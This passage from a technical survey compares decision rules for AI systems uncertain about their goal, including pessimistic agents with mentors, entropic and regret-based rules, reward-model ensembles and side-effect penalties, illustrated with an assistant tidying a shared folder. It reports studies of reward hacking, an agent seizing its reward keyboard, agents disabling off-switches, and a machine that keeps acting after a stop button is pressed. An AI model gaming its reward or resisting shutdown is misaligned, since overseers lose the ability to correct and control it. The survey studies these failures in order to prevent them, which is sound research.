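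The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, except within known groups of similar outcomes. A system that has learned about human aims from a large amount of text may generalise much better than this assumption allows.

Adding readings indiscriminately brings back the problem of vetoes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this in a version of their model where the person can switch the robot off. If the person plans for the worst way the robot might earn its proxy reward, their best choice is to switch it off immediately.

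### Keeping only the most credible readings

One remedy is to start with a very large class of readings and consider the worst case among only the credible ones. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an idealised agent that does this with world-models, which predict the agent's observations and rewards. Two world-models can agree about every physical event and differ only about what earns reward, so uncertainty about which model is right includes uncertainty about the goal.

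At each step, the agent updates its credences using everything it has seen. It then keeps models in order from most to least probable until their total credence exceeds a threshold $\beta$, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

Applied to the folder with the "leave this folder alone" reading, R4, the threshold decides everything:

| Threshold $\beta$ | Readings kept | Choice |
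|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | R1 | Delete |
| 0.85 | R1, R2 | Archive |
| 0.95 | R1, R2, R3 | Label |
| 0.995 | R1, R2, R3, R4 | Do nothing |

The ranking also depends on how the assistant counts readings. If it split R1 into 60 equally probable versions, each would have a credence of 0.0099, just below R4's 0.01. R4 would then rank third, and even a threshold of 0.5 would keep it. The assistant should therefore merge identical readings before ranking them.

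Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to hand over an action, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor according to its credences, then works out how well the sampled mentor would do in the sampled world. The mentor acts if this value beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. In the folder example, the agent would ask the manager instead of doing nothing.

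The main guarantee concerns events that have never happened before, such as the loss of the only copy of a contract. Take any such event $E$ that a program within the agent's class of models could detect. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although the mentor might. Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial credence in the true world-model, $\mu$. The number $c_E$ compares this with the credence in a twin model, which matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

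The proof works because no observation can separate the twin from the truth before $E$ happens, so the ratio of their credences stays at $c_E$ until then. The chance that the credence in the truth ever drops to $1/k$ of its initial value is also at most $1/k$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent therefore probably keeps the twin among its models. As long as it does, any policy that causes $E$ straight away has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either prefers another policy or lets the mentor act.

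The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the initial credence in the twin. If it is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999, so the agent may ignore at most one part in 100 million of its total credence. Cohen and Hutter say that a long initial period of mentor-led actions could relax this requirement by raising the credence in the truth.

Pessimism might also help when the goal is ambiguous. In an informal example, Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators type in its rewards. On one model, reward depends on the number typed at the keyboard, and on another it depends on how satisfied the operators are. An agent that averages over the two models might seize the keyboard to test which is right, but an agent that keeps both and plans for the worst would not, because the operators would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter say that this does not settle the matter.

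The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero. But there is no bound on how long this takes, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple classes of models. The true model must also belong to the class, so the method helps with missing readings only if the class is large enough to contain the intended one. The guarantee also does not stop the agent from repeating an old mistake, so if someone has already lost the only copy of a contract, the agent could still lose the only copy of another.

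### How much caution to buy

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the worst case only to block harmful actions, and leaves the choice among the remaining actions to another rule. It assumes that the agent's credences can cover different interpretations of a safety rule as well as different theories of the world. The method keeps a theory if its credence is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined credence in that theory and all the more probable ones. It rejects an action if the probability of harm is too high under any theory it has kept.

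If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the initial credence in the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. For example, if the true theory starts with a credence of 1%, an $\alpha$ below 0.0005 gives at least a 95% chance of always keeping it.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game with ten actions, where a reward above a certain level triggered an explosion that ended the round. With $\alpha$ near zero, the method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler safeguard that averaged the probability of harm over all the theories. The game was small, but these results don't clearly show a setting of $\alpha$ that gives much more safety than averaging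 without giving up too much reward.

However, averaging can miss dangers that a worst case would catch. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) compares two ways of keeping an agent close to the behaviour of a person it has learned to imitate. The paper finds that an agent kept close to an average over its models of the person can exploit obscure possibilities that the average doesn't quite rule out. With a worst case over the credible models, the agent must avoid anything the person *might* never do, which is stricter than avoiding only what the person would definitely never do.

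Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an averaging agent cautious by having it believe that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent learns from experience to expect good rewards from familiar behaviour, but it still believes that anything new might bring the loss. If $L$ is 1,000, even a 0.1% chance of $-L$ outweighs the largest possible gain from a new action. The expectation rule switches from Delete to Archive for the same reason when Delete's loss under R4 rises to 1,000. The design is deliberately fanatical about losses, and a mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.

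Ebtekar and Cohen prove a tighter safety bound than Cohen and Hutter, and they also bound how quickly the agent catches up with the best of several mentors. The second bound weakens roughly in proportion to the square of $L$, so the agent may take longer to become useful when the loss is more severe.

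## Is there a workable rule between the average and the worst case?

The expectation rule uses the credences exactly as given, while the maximin rule ignores them, so an actor who trusts the credences only roughly may want something in between. One compromise is to drop improbable readings and take the worst case among the rest, but a small change in the cut-off can abruptly change which plan is chosen. A smoother compromise is to judge each plan as if an opponent could shift credence towards the readings that make it look bad, but incurred a penalty for doing so.

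### An opponent who pays to move credence

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) work out this idea for language models in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and the language model is then trained to give answers that score highly. Since the reward model may be wrong, Hahami and colleagues replace its single score with a probability distribution over scores. A list of readings with credences is one such distribution.

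Suppose the opponent changes the credences from $p_i$ to $q_i$. The price is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

which is zero if nothing has moved and grows as $q$ departs from $p$. The opponent wants to make the plan's average score plus this price as low as possible:

$$\min_q \Bigl[\sum_i q_i\, g_i(a) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Bigr].$$

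To solve this, let

$$Z = \sum_i p_i\, e^{-g_i(a)/\beta} \quad\text{and}\quad q_i^* = \frac{p_i\, e^{-g_i(a)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Substituting these into the expression in brackets turns it into

$$-\beta \log Z + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The second term is never negative and vanishes only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the opponent's best choice. What remains is the plan's effective score,

$$-\beta \log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-g_i(a)/\beta}.$$

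This is the entropic formula, and the entropic rule chooses the plan with the highest effective score. For Delete in the folder table, with $\beta = 10$, the opponent moves the credences in R1, R2 and R3 from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.38, 0.47 and 0.14. This lowers Delete's average from 6.5 to 4.60, and adding the opponent's penalty of 0.95 gives an effective score of 5.55.

When $\beta$ is large, moving credence costs so much that the opponent leaves it almost where it was, and the effective score approaches the average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the opponent can put everything on the plan's worst reading, and the effective score approaches the minimum. For values in between, a series expansion gives

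$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots,$$

where $\mu$ is the plan's average score across readings, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the scores are. To a first approximation, then, the rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement between readings. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the series stops after the variance term and the approximation is exact.

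Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a penalty, though. Hahami and colleagues also derive a mirror image of the formula, $\beta \log \sum_i p_i e^{g_i(a)/\beta}$, by treating $e^{g/\beta}$ as the chance that an answer counts as optimal and averaging over the uncertain scores. That version rewards disagreement, and at $\beta = 10$ it raises Delete's score to 7.35. Someone who prefers the cautious version needs a separate reason, such as the risk that an optimiser will exploit the reward model's mistakes.

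### Running it on the folder

| $\beta$ | Delete | Archive | Label | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.41 | 5.99 | 4.00 | Delete |
| 10 | 5.55 | 5.91 | 4.00 | Archive |
| 1 | 2.09 | 4.89 | 4.00 | Archive |
| 0.4 | 1.47 | 3.91 | 4.00 | Label |

Archive wins for every $\beta$ between about 0.44 and 17, so the assistant doesn't need a precise value here. Label's effective score is the same for every $\beta$ because all readings give it the same score, so the opponent can't lower it.

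The Nash product rule also chooses Archive, but it has no parameter for adjusting caution. Its degree of caution depends on how far the plans are from the default. The entropic rule has such a parameter, $\beta$, but $\beta$ is measured in points, so it means nothing until the readings share a scale. The readings' zeros must also be comparable, because adding $c$ points to every score under one reading has the same effect as multiplying that reading's credence by $e^{-c/\beta}$ and rescaling. For an extra 2 points, the factor is 0.82 at $\beta = 10$, which hardly matters, and 0.007 at $\beta = 0.4$, which removes nearly all of the reading's weight.

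In return, the entropic rule gives no reading an automatic veto. On R4, which has 1% credence, the manager wanted the folder left alone, and Delete scores −50, Archive −5 and Label −1. Maximin and the Nash product measured from doing nothing both select doing nothing. At $\beta = 10$ the entropic rule still selects Archive, which scores 5.71, while Delete drops to −7.19. At $\beta = 1$ it selects Label, and it selects doing nothing only when $\beta$ is below about 0.22.

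Enormous gains have little effect on it if $\beta$ is small compared with the payoff. Share, the plan that scored 10,000 under a reading with 1% credence and 1 under the others, gets an effective score of 1.10 at $\beta = 10$, and a larger payoff would barely raise it. But at $\beta = 1{,}000$, Share scores about 11 and wins.

The entropic rule also favours any change that raises a plan's score on a reading with some credence and lowers it on none, since raising any $g_i$ lowers $Z$. Subtracting only the variance penalty $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ from the average doesn't guarantee this. Label has gains of 4, 4 and 4, and Label-plus has 6, 4 and 4. At $\beta = 0.3$ the full formula gives Label-plus 4.27, but the average minus the penalty gives it 3.6, less than Label's 4, because the extra gain made the scores uneven. The penalized average can even be lower than a plan's worst score. At $\beta =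 1$ it gives Delete −2.7, although Delete scores at least 1 on every reading. Hahami and colleagues point out the same defect in an ensemble of ten reward models, of which eight score a suspect answer highly and two don't.

An older proposal comes close to the same rule. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas wanted a rule less rigid than maximin because they expected maximin to choose inaction most of the time for a machine with dozens of objectives. One of their formulas sums $1 - e^{-x}$ over the objectives, which ranks plans exactly as the entropic formula does with equal credences and $\beta = 1$. Another uses $\log(x+1)$ for gains and $1 - e^{-x}$ for losses, so it treats gains much as the Nash product does and losses as the entropic rule does. In four small grid worlds, agents using this hybrid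 learned faster than agents using an existing method that gave priority to a threshold on the safety objective. Each world had only two objectives, so the results don't show how the hybrid would perform with dozens.

### Averaging over the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average score over the worst fraction of the credence. For the worst 40% in the folder table, Delete's average covers R2 and R3:

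$$\frac{0.3\times1 + 0.1\times2}{0.4} = 1.25.$$

Archive gets 4.5 and Label 4, so Archive wins, as it does for any fraction between 20% and about 83%. A larger fraction selects Delete and a smaller one selects Label. This rule also has an imaginary opponent, who can move credence between readings without penalty but can't multiply any reading's credence by more than a fixed factor. For the worst 40%, that factor is 2.5.

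That cap makes CVaR much less sensitive to extreme losses. If Delete scored −1,000 under R4, its average over the worst 40% would be about −24, while the entropic formula at $\beta = 10$ gives −954, almost the full loss. Hahami and colleagues therefore suggest CVaR where extreme scores are common enough to make the exponential unstable. But CVaR ignores gains outside the worst fraction, so at 40% Label-plus ties with Label, as it does under maximin.

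### Regret instead of score

A plan's regret under a reading is the gap between its score and the best score any available plan achieves under that reading. Minimax regret chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Reading | Delete | Archive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| R2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| R3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Archive wins without any credences or agreed zero points, because adding a constant to all of a reading's scores changes its best score by the same amount. The readings' scores must still be in the same units.

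Doing nothing is also less safe under the regret rule, which counts missed gains, than under maximin, which treats inaction as harmless wherever it scores zero. With R4 on the list, doing nothing has a regret of 10, because under R1 it forgoes everything Delete would have achieved. Archive still wins, with a largest regret of 5.

That same feature lets a huge payoff under one reading determine what minimax regret chooses, however unlikely the reading. Once Share is available, every other plan has a regret of at least 9,995 under the reading that favours Share, while Share's largest regret is 9. The rule would therefore pick Share even if the credence in that reading were one in a billion. By contrast, the expectation rule stops choosing Share when that credence is small enough.

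Adding a losing plan can also change which plan minimax regret selects. Suppose the assistant could send the auditor a complete copy of the folder and tidy nothing, for gains of 0, 0 and 10. This plan has a regret of 10 under R1, so it loses. But it raises the best score under R3 from 4 to 10, which raises Archive's largest regret to 7 and leaves Label's at 6, so Label now wins.

### Reward models as readings

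Engineers have tried several of these rules on language models by training an ensemble of reward models, each of which scores every answer and serves as one reading of what people want. They hope that when one model overrates an answer, the others won't, and that the ensemble will therefore reduce reward hacking, in which training exploits a reward model's errors to raise the score without improving the answers.

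Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters standing in for human judgement. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained five much smaller models on those labels, using the same data but different random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Then they optimised against the combined score and checked the results with the gold model.

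One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt. All three combinations beat single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimising the mean eventually lowered the gold score while the ensemble's score kept rising. The minimum and the variance penalty avoided this.

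They also trained the language model by reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules alone reduced the problem, and combining them with a small penalty for drifting from the original model removed it. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which clearly lowered quality. The variance penalty worked for most values of $\lambda$ they tried, and adding a fifth member to an ensemble of four usually helped little.

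Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got a less encouraging result with human labels. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models. All 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. In effect, the human comparisons fit several readings of the goal.

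The next table gives results for ensembles of five of their largest reward models, each pretrained separately. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which an even larger reward model scored the chosen answer higher than an ordinary one.

| Scoring rule | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 79.7 |
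| Minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

The plain mean did best, and the minimum was the weakest way to combine the five. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smallest reward models, on summaries. Noise is a likely reason these results differ from those of Coste and colleagues. Small models that learn from randomly flipped labels make many independent errors, and a minimum is good at catching those.

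Taking the minimum also requires scores with a shared zero point, which reward models don't provide. They are trained only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt changes nothing in training. Two members can end up with different constants, which makes the minimum of their scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had to add a training term that pulls each pair's scores towards zero.

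Later work reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with three output heads on an otherwise shared network, which performed about as well as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own small adapters, inserted throughout a shared network, resisted reward hacking better than separate heads did. But members that share more are more likely to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

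### Training for low regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build their uncertainty set around a single reward model instead of an ensemble. For each prompt, the set contains every list of possible true scores that differs from the reward model's scores by at most $\delta$ points in total.

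Suppose the reward model scores three possible answers 3, 2 and 0, and $\delta = 2$. The language model has to choose a probability $\pi_i$ for each answer, whose score is $\hat r_i$. To protect the worst-case *score*, it should maximise

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i,$$

because the opponent does most damage by lowering the score of the likeliest answer. The solution gives the top two answers a probability of 0.5 each. The penalty depends only on how large the biggest probability is, and not on which answer has it, so the rule spreads its bets without much regard for the ranking.

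For the worst-case *regret*, the opponent's best move is to raise the score of a promising answer that the model neglects. The language model should then maximise

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \max_i\,(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i),$$

which leads to probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The model still hedges, but it leans towards the answer that the reward model ranks first. Its largest possible regret is 0.75, compared with 1.5 for the even split. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, even with the wrong distances between them, training for regret does at least as well in true quality as training for the worst-case score.

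A real model can't list every possible answer, so the training method samples a group of answers and adds a bonus to their rewards, mainly for high-scoring answers that the current model rarely gives. The allowance $\delta$ grows as the model drifts from its starting point, since the reward model becomes less reliable farther from that point.

The experiment trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and checked its answers with a second reward model that took no part in the updates. The figures are the best improvement over the starting model that each method reached at any time, averaged over five runs:

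- regret: 1.43
- GRPO, a standard method without protection: 1.27
- ensemble with a variance penalty: 1.00
- ensemble mean: 0.94
- worst-case score: 0.79

Protecting the worst-case score did more harm than good, although it used the same information about uncertainty as the regret method. The regret method's lead over GRPO is less secure, because a cruder version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled answer reached only 1.17, and because Wang and colleagues tuned the method's settings with the help of a stronger reward model. Ensembles scored low here but clearly beat single reward models in the two 2023 studies, so the results depend heavily on the set-up.

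Regret can also help when training itself leaves two goals hard to tell apart. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" both fit almost everything the mouse experienced. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns the unintended goal and pursues it competently in new situations.

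Their theory explains why maximising the average allows this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which the two goals require different behaviour, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can produce a mouse that always runs to the corner, because this behaviour lowers the average reward by at most $\alpha$. Under minimax regret, an opponent chooses the mazes and can concentrate on those where running to the corner fails. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best result then has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of mazes, however rare those mazes were in training.

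In the experiments, ordinary training on random mazes produced corner-runners until revealing mazes made up about 10% of the total. Methods that looked for high-regret mazes worked at 1%, and some at less. The most advanced one, given the exact best score for each maze, worked at every positive share tested, down to one in 100,000. But in a harder game with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best score from the mouse's own past successes. The mouse had rarely done well in the revealing levels, so the estimates for those levels were too low.

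Maximising the worst-case score would not be a safe substitute. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can misgeneralise if some mazes offer little reward whatever the mouse does. Those mazes then remain the worst case, so the opponent gains nothing by presenting mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

This method assumes that the correct reward is available in the revealing mazes, so that practice can settle which goal was meant. The assistant with the shared folder has no such reward, but it could still look for the files on which the manager's possible goals disagree most and ask about those first.

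### Setting β, and readings that share a mistake

No theory fixes $\beta$. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original language model, and Hahami and colleagues suggest using its coefficient as $\beta$, which makes the variance weight $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. They say this is only for simplicity, because the two numbers have different purposes. Coste and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and compared the results on the gold model. Wang and colleagues set their own allowance $\delta$ by measuring how far the reward model's scores differed from a stronger model's on a small sample of prompts. Both methods need a better judge than the reward model, at least for a while.

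An actor without one can set $\beta$ by deciding which losses should stop a plan. If a reading has credence $p$ and the plan loses at least

$$\beta \log(1/p)$$

under it, the effective score is below zero whatever the other readings promise, so doing nothing is better. With $\beta = 10$, a 1% reading blocks any plan that loses 46 points or more under it. The assistant could ask the manager how bad a one-in-a-hundred mistake would have to be before leaving the folder untouched, and work back to $\beta$ from the answer.

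No value of $\beta$ helps if the readings are wrong in the same way. Suppose five reward models all give a bad answer 10 points. The variance is zero, and the mean, the minimum, the entropic formula and CVaR all equal 10 at every setting. If all five models also rank that answer first, its regret is zero. Building the uncertainty set from every reward function that correlates well with the proxy, for example, at least doesn't depend on the models disagreeing.

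Eisenstein and colleagues observed this. When they trained a model for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, although it was roughly 8% among both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, since a vague statement is harder to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes favorably. Because the members were trained on the same comparisons, their scores differed on borderline answers but agreed on answers unlike anything in the data, and training pushed the model toward answers of that second kind.

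Even genuine disagreement is hard to measure with only a few members. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five scores has a typical error of about 71%. Doubling the variance by mistake has the same effect on the penalty as halving $\beta$. They also object to the usual training labels, which record a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same win and so make the reward model overconfident. Labels that keep the rater's degree of confidence should reduce this problem.

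Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution at an earlier stage can backfire. They first trained a language model to stay close to its original behaviour, using three strengths of restraint, and then trained it further on the mean score of three reward models. As the restraint increased, their measure of damage from reward hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146, and the reward models disagreed more. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because three numbers would be in increasing order one time in six by chance, and the least restrained model had by far the most erratic results.

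A penalty for unfamiliar answers may catch errors that all the members share. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. On school-level maths problems, choosing by reward alone peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidate answers. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% with 512 candidates. Accuracy depended on the penalty's weight. In a separate sweep, final accuracy was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8.

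On varied reasoning tasks outside the small network's training, the score from using reward alone fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. With the penalty, it fell only to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer gave 22.1%.

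## Does keeping side effects small protect against a misread goal?

A penalty on unfamiliar answers keeps a language model close to what it already does well. A broader penalty limits how much a machine changes anything. The assistant can't list everything the manager cares about in the shared folder, but most of it is probably acceptable as it is. A plan that changes little in the folder should therefore do little damage, even if the assistant has misunderstood the request.

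### Maximin measured from the status quo

The most direct design uses the maximin rule. Let $V$ be the list of readings, $X$ the outcome and $O$ what the machine has observed. The designer takes shutting down immediately as the default, so that it has an expected score of zero under every reading $v$. The machine then looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{v \in V}\ \mathbb{E}[v(X) \mid O;\pi].$$

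The machine therefore does something else only if it expects no loss under any reading, so R4, the "leave this folder alone" reading, can rule out Delete, Archive and Label.

The promise also depends on what information the machine has. Suppose the assistant hasn't opened a folder that is equally likely to hold contracts or photographs. If the folder holds contracts, one policy gains 10 points under R1 and loses 4 under R3. If it holds photographs, the two scores swap. Before the assistant looks, the policy's expected gain is 3 points under both readings, so maximin accepts it. But a manager who knows that the folder holds contracts knows that the policy will lose 4 points under R3. For the promise to hold, the machine therefore needs all the relevant information its users have, and people can't write all of that down.

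Since a machine that never acts is useless, a variant adds a small multiple of the goal $u$ that the machine was given:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Bigl(\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[u(X)] + \min_{v \in V}\mathbb{E}[v(X)]\Bigr).$$

If shutting down also scores zero under $u$, the chosen policy's total can't be negative, so the loss under any reading is at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected gain under $u$. In the folder example, let $u$ be R1 and keep R4 on the list. Under R4, Delete scores −50, Archive −5 and Label −1. The assistant does nothing if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25, picks Label between 0.25 and about 1.33, Archive from there up to 15, and Delete above 15.

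The goal term could also make the machine respond to a stop button. If people are more likely to press the button when $u$ is wrong, a press is evidence against $u$, and the machine should pursue $u$ less. But the design's author points out that the machine may not stop. Suppose the assistant has labelled half the files, which lowers its R4 score by half a point, when the manager presses the button. The assistant drops R1, and the best remaining way to raise its lowest score is to remove the labels, so it starts a new job instead of stopping. With a folder this is a nuisance, but a more powerful machine could do serious damage while undoing its earlier effects.

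Replacing the machine is less of a problem than it might seem. After a shutdown, people would build a better one, so blocking the new machine counts as a loss under the new machine's goal. That protection disappears if the new goal isn't on the original machine's list of possible goals.

### Lavaland

A designer who forgot something when writing the goal will probably forget it when listing readings too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by working out the list from the reward function the designer wrote and the situations the designer had in mind.

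In their example, a robot must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer writes a reward that works well on test maps of grass and dirt. The robot then meets lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and if it takes the reward literally, it drives straight through.

The method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the training maps. Let $w^*$ be the weights of the intended reward and $\tilde w$ the weights that the designer wrote. If $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of the routes that $\tilde w$ produces in training, the model is

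$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\bigr),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this into credences over the intended weights. No training map contained lava, so the lava weight made no difference to behaviour in training, and the written reward is no evidence about it. The robot stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start, while it learns a good deal about grass.

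Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it gives equal credence to lava weights of −10, 0 and 10. The average is zero, so under the expectation rule the robot treats lava as harmless ground and takes any shortcut across it. Under the maximin rule, it counts each lava square as −10 and goes around.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of taking the worst case over a sample of candidate weights. One finds the worst candidate for the whole route, and the other finds the worst candidate for each square. The second method kept the robot out of the lava much more reliably. They suggest that the sampling is responsible, since a single candidate rarely gives a low weight to every kind of terrain at once. But the second method can score a route using a combination of weights that no candidate contains. If one candidate gives grass a low weight and another gives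 dirt a low weight, a route over both is scored with both low weights, so this planner is even more cautious than maximin over the readings.

The test maps were 5% lava, and the experiment measured how often the robot touched it. In one version, the robot's features included an indicator for lava. In another, two sensors gave matching readings on the training maps, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. In both versions, the cautious robot avoided the lava much more often than the literal one.

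The harder versions had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each square. When the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers, the cautious robot did about as well as before. When the reward used the output of a classifier whose only classes were grass, dirt and target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot also avoids good things it hasn't seen before, such as "a giant pot of gold". If the possible weights for an unfamiliar object are −1 and 1,000, a robot using maximin still goes around it. They expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. The method also relies on there being a weighted sum of the robot's features that comes close to the intended reward. If the robot saw terrain only as colour values, there would probably be no such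 sum.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a penalty that doesn't require a list of plausible readings. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises actions that change how well the agent could do if it pursued a set of auxiliary reward functions instead. These functions may be random.

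Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could collect under auxiliary function $i$ if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then pursued $i$ as well as possible. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

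where $R$ is the written reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase makes it harder to do well under every function that rewards having an intact vase, so it incurs a penalty although nobody mentioned vases. The hope is that the intended goal depends on many of the same things as the auxiliary ones.

Adding up absolute changes is very different from taking a minimum. Suppose there are ten auxiliary functions and three plans:

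| Plan | Effect on the ten attainable scores | Sum of absolute changes | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one falls by 10, the rest stay the same | 10 | −10 |
| B | each falls by 1.5 | 15 | −1.5 |
| C | each rises by 2 | 20 | 2 |

AUP gives A the smallest penalty and C the largest, while maximin ranks them in the opposite order. AUP can therefore allow a useful enough plan despite a large loss under a single function. It also treats improvements as side effects. This is awkward for the assistant because a folder in which people can find things makes many later tasks easier, which is what the manager wants under R2.

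The penalty counts gains as well as losses so that it applies when an agent disables its off switch. An agent about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing under any reward function, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can attain. A penalty on decreases alone would not count this increase.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grid maps, along with variants of AUP that each changed one design choice. They also tested an ordinary agent and relative reachability, an older method that penalises losing access to possible situations. AUP passed all five tests.

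| What the agent should not do | Which other designs failed |
|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner for good | Ordinary agent |
| Bump into a walking person | Ordinary agent |
| Disable its off-switch | Ordinary agent; relative reachability; AUP penalising only decreases; AUP comparing with the starting state; AUP without planning ahead |
| Save a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then put it back | Relative reachability; AUP comparing with never having acted |
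| Block a pallet on its way to a person | AUP comparing with the starting state |

The vase test shows how the choice of default can create bad incentives. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. An agent that compares the world with that outcome is penalized for as long as the vase survives, so it collects its reward and then lets the vase break. Comparing each action with doing nothing *at that moment* removes this incentive. But a single-step comparison barely detects an action whose effect comes later, such as disabling the switch before the shutdown is due, so the successful version simulated nine steps.

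Five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent the side effects in the crate test, which supports the idea that very different goals depend on many of the same things. The penalty can also produce inaction, because reaching the target in these tests ends the episode, and the agent then can't earn anything under any auxiliary function. This makes the penalty fraction 1, so finishing is worth $1-\lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes.

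*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) puts several kinds of side-effect term into one framework. At the end of its task, the agent gets an extra reward based on how well others could do from the state it leaves behind. This reward can be the average over possible value functions, the lowest value under any function with positive probability, or an average that counts losses but ignores gains.

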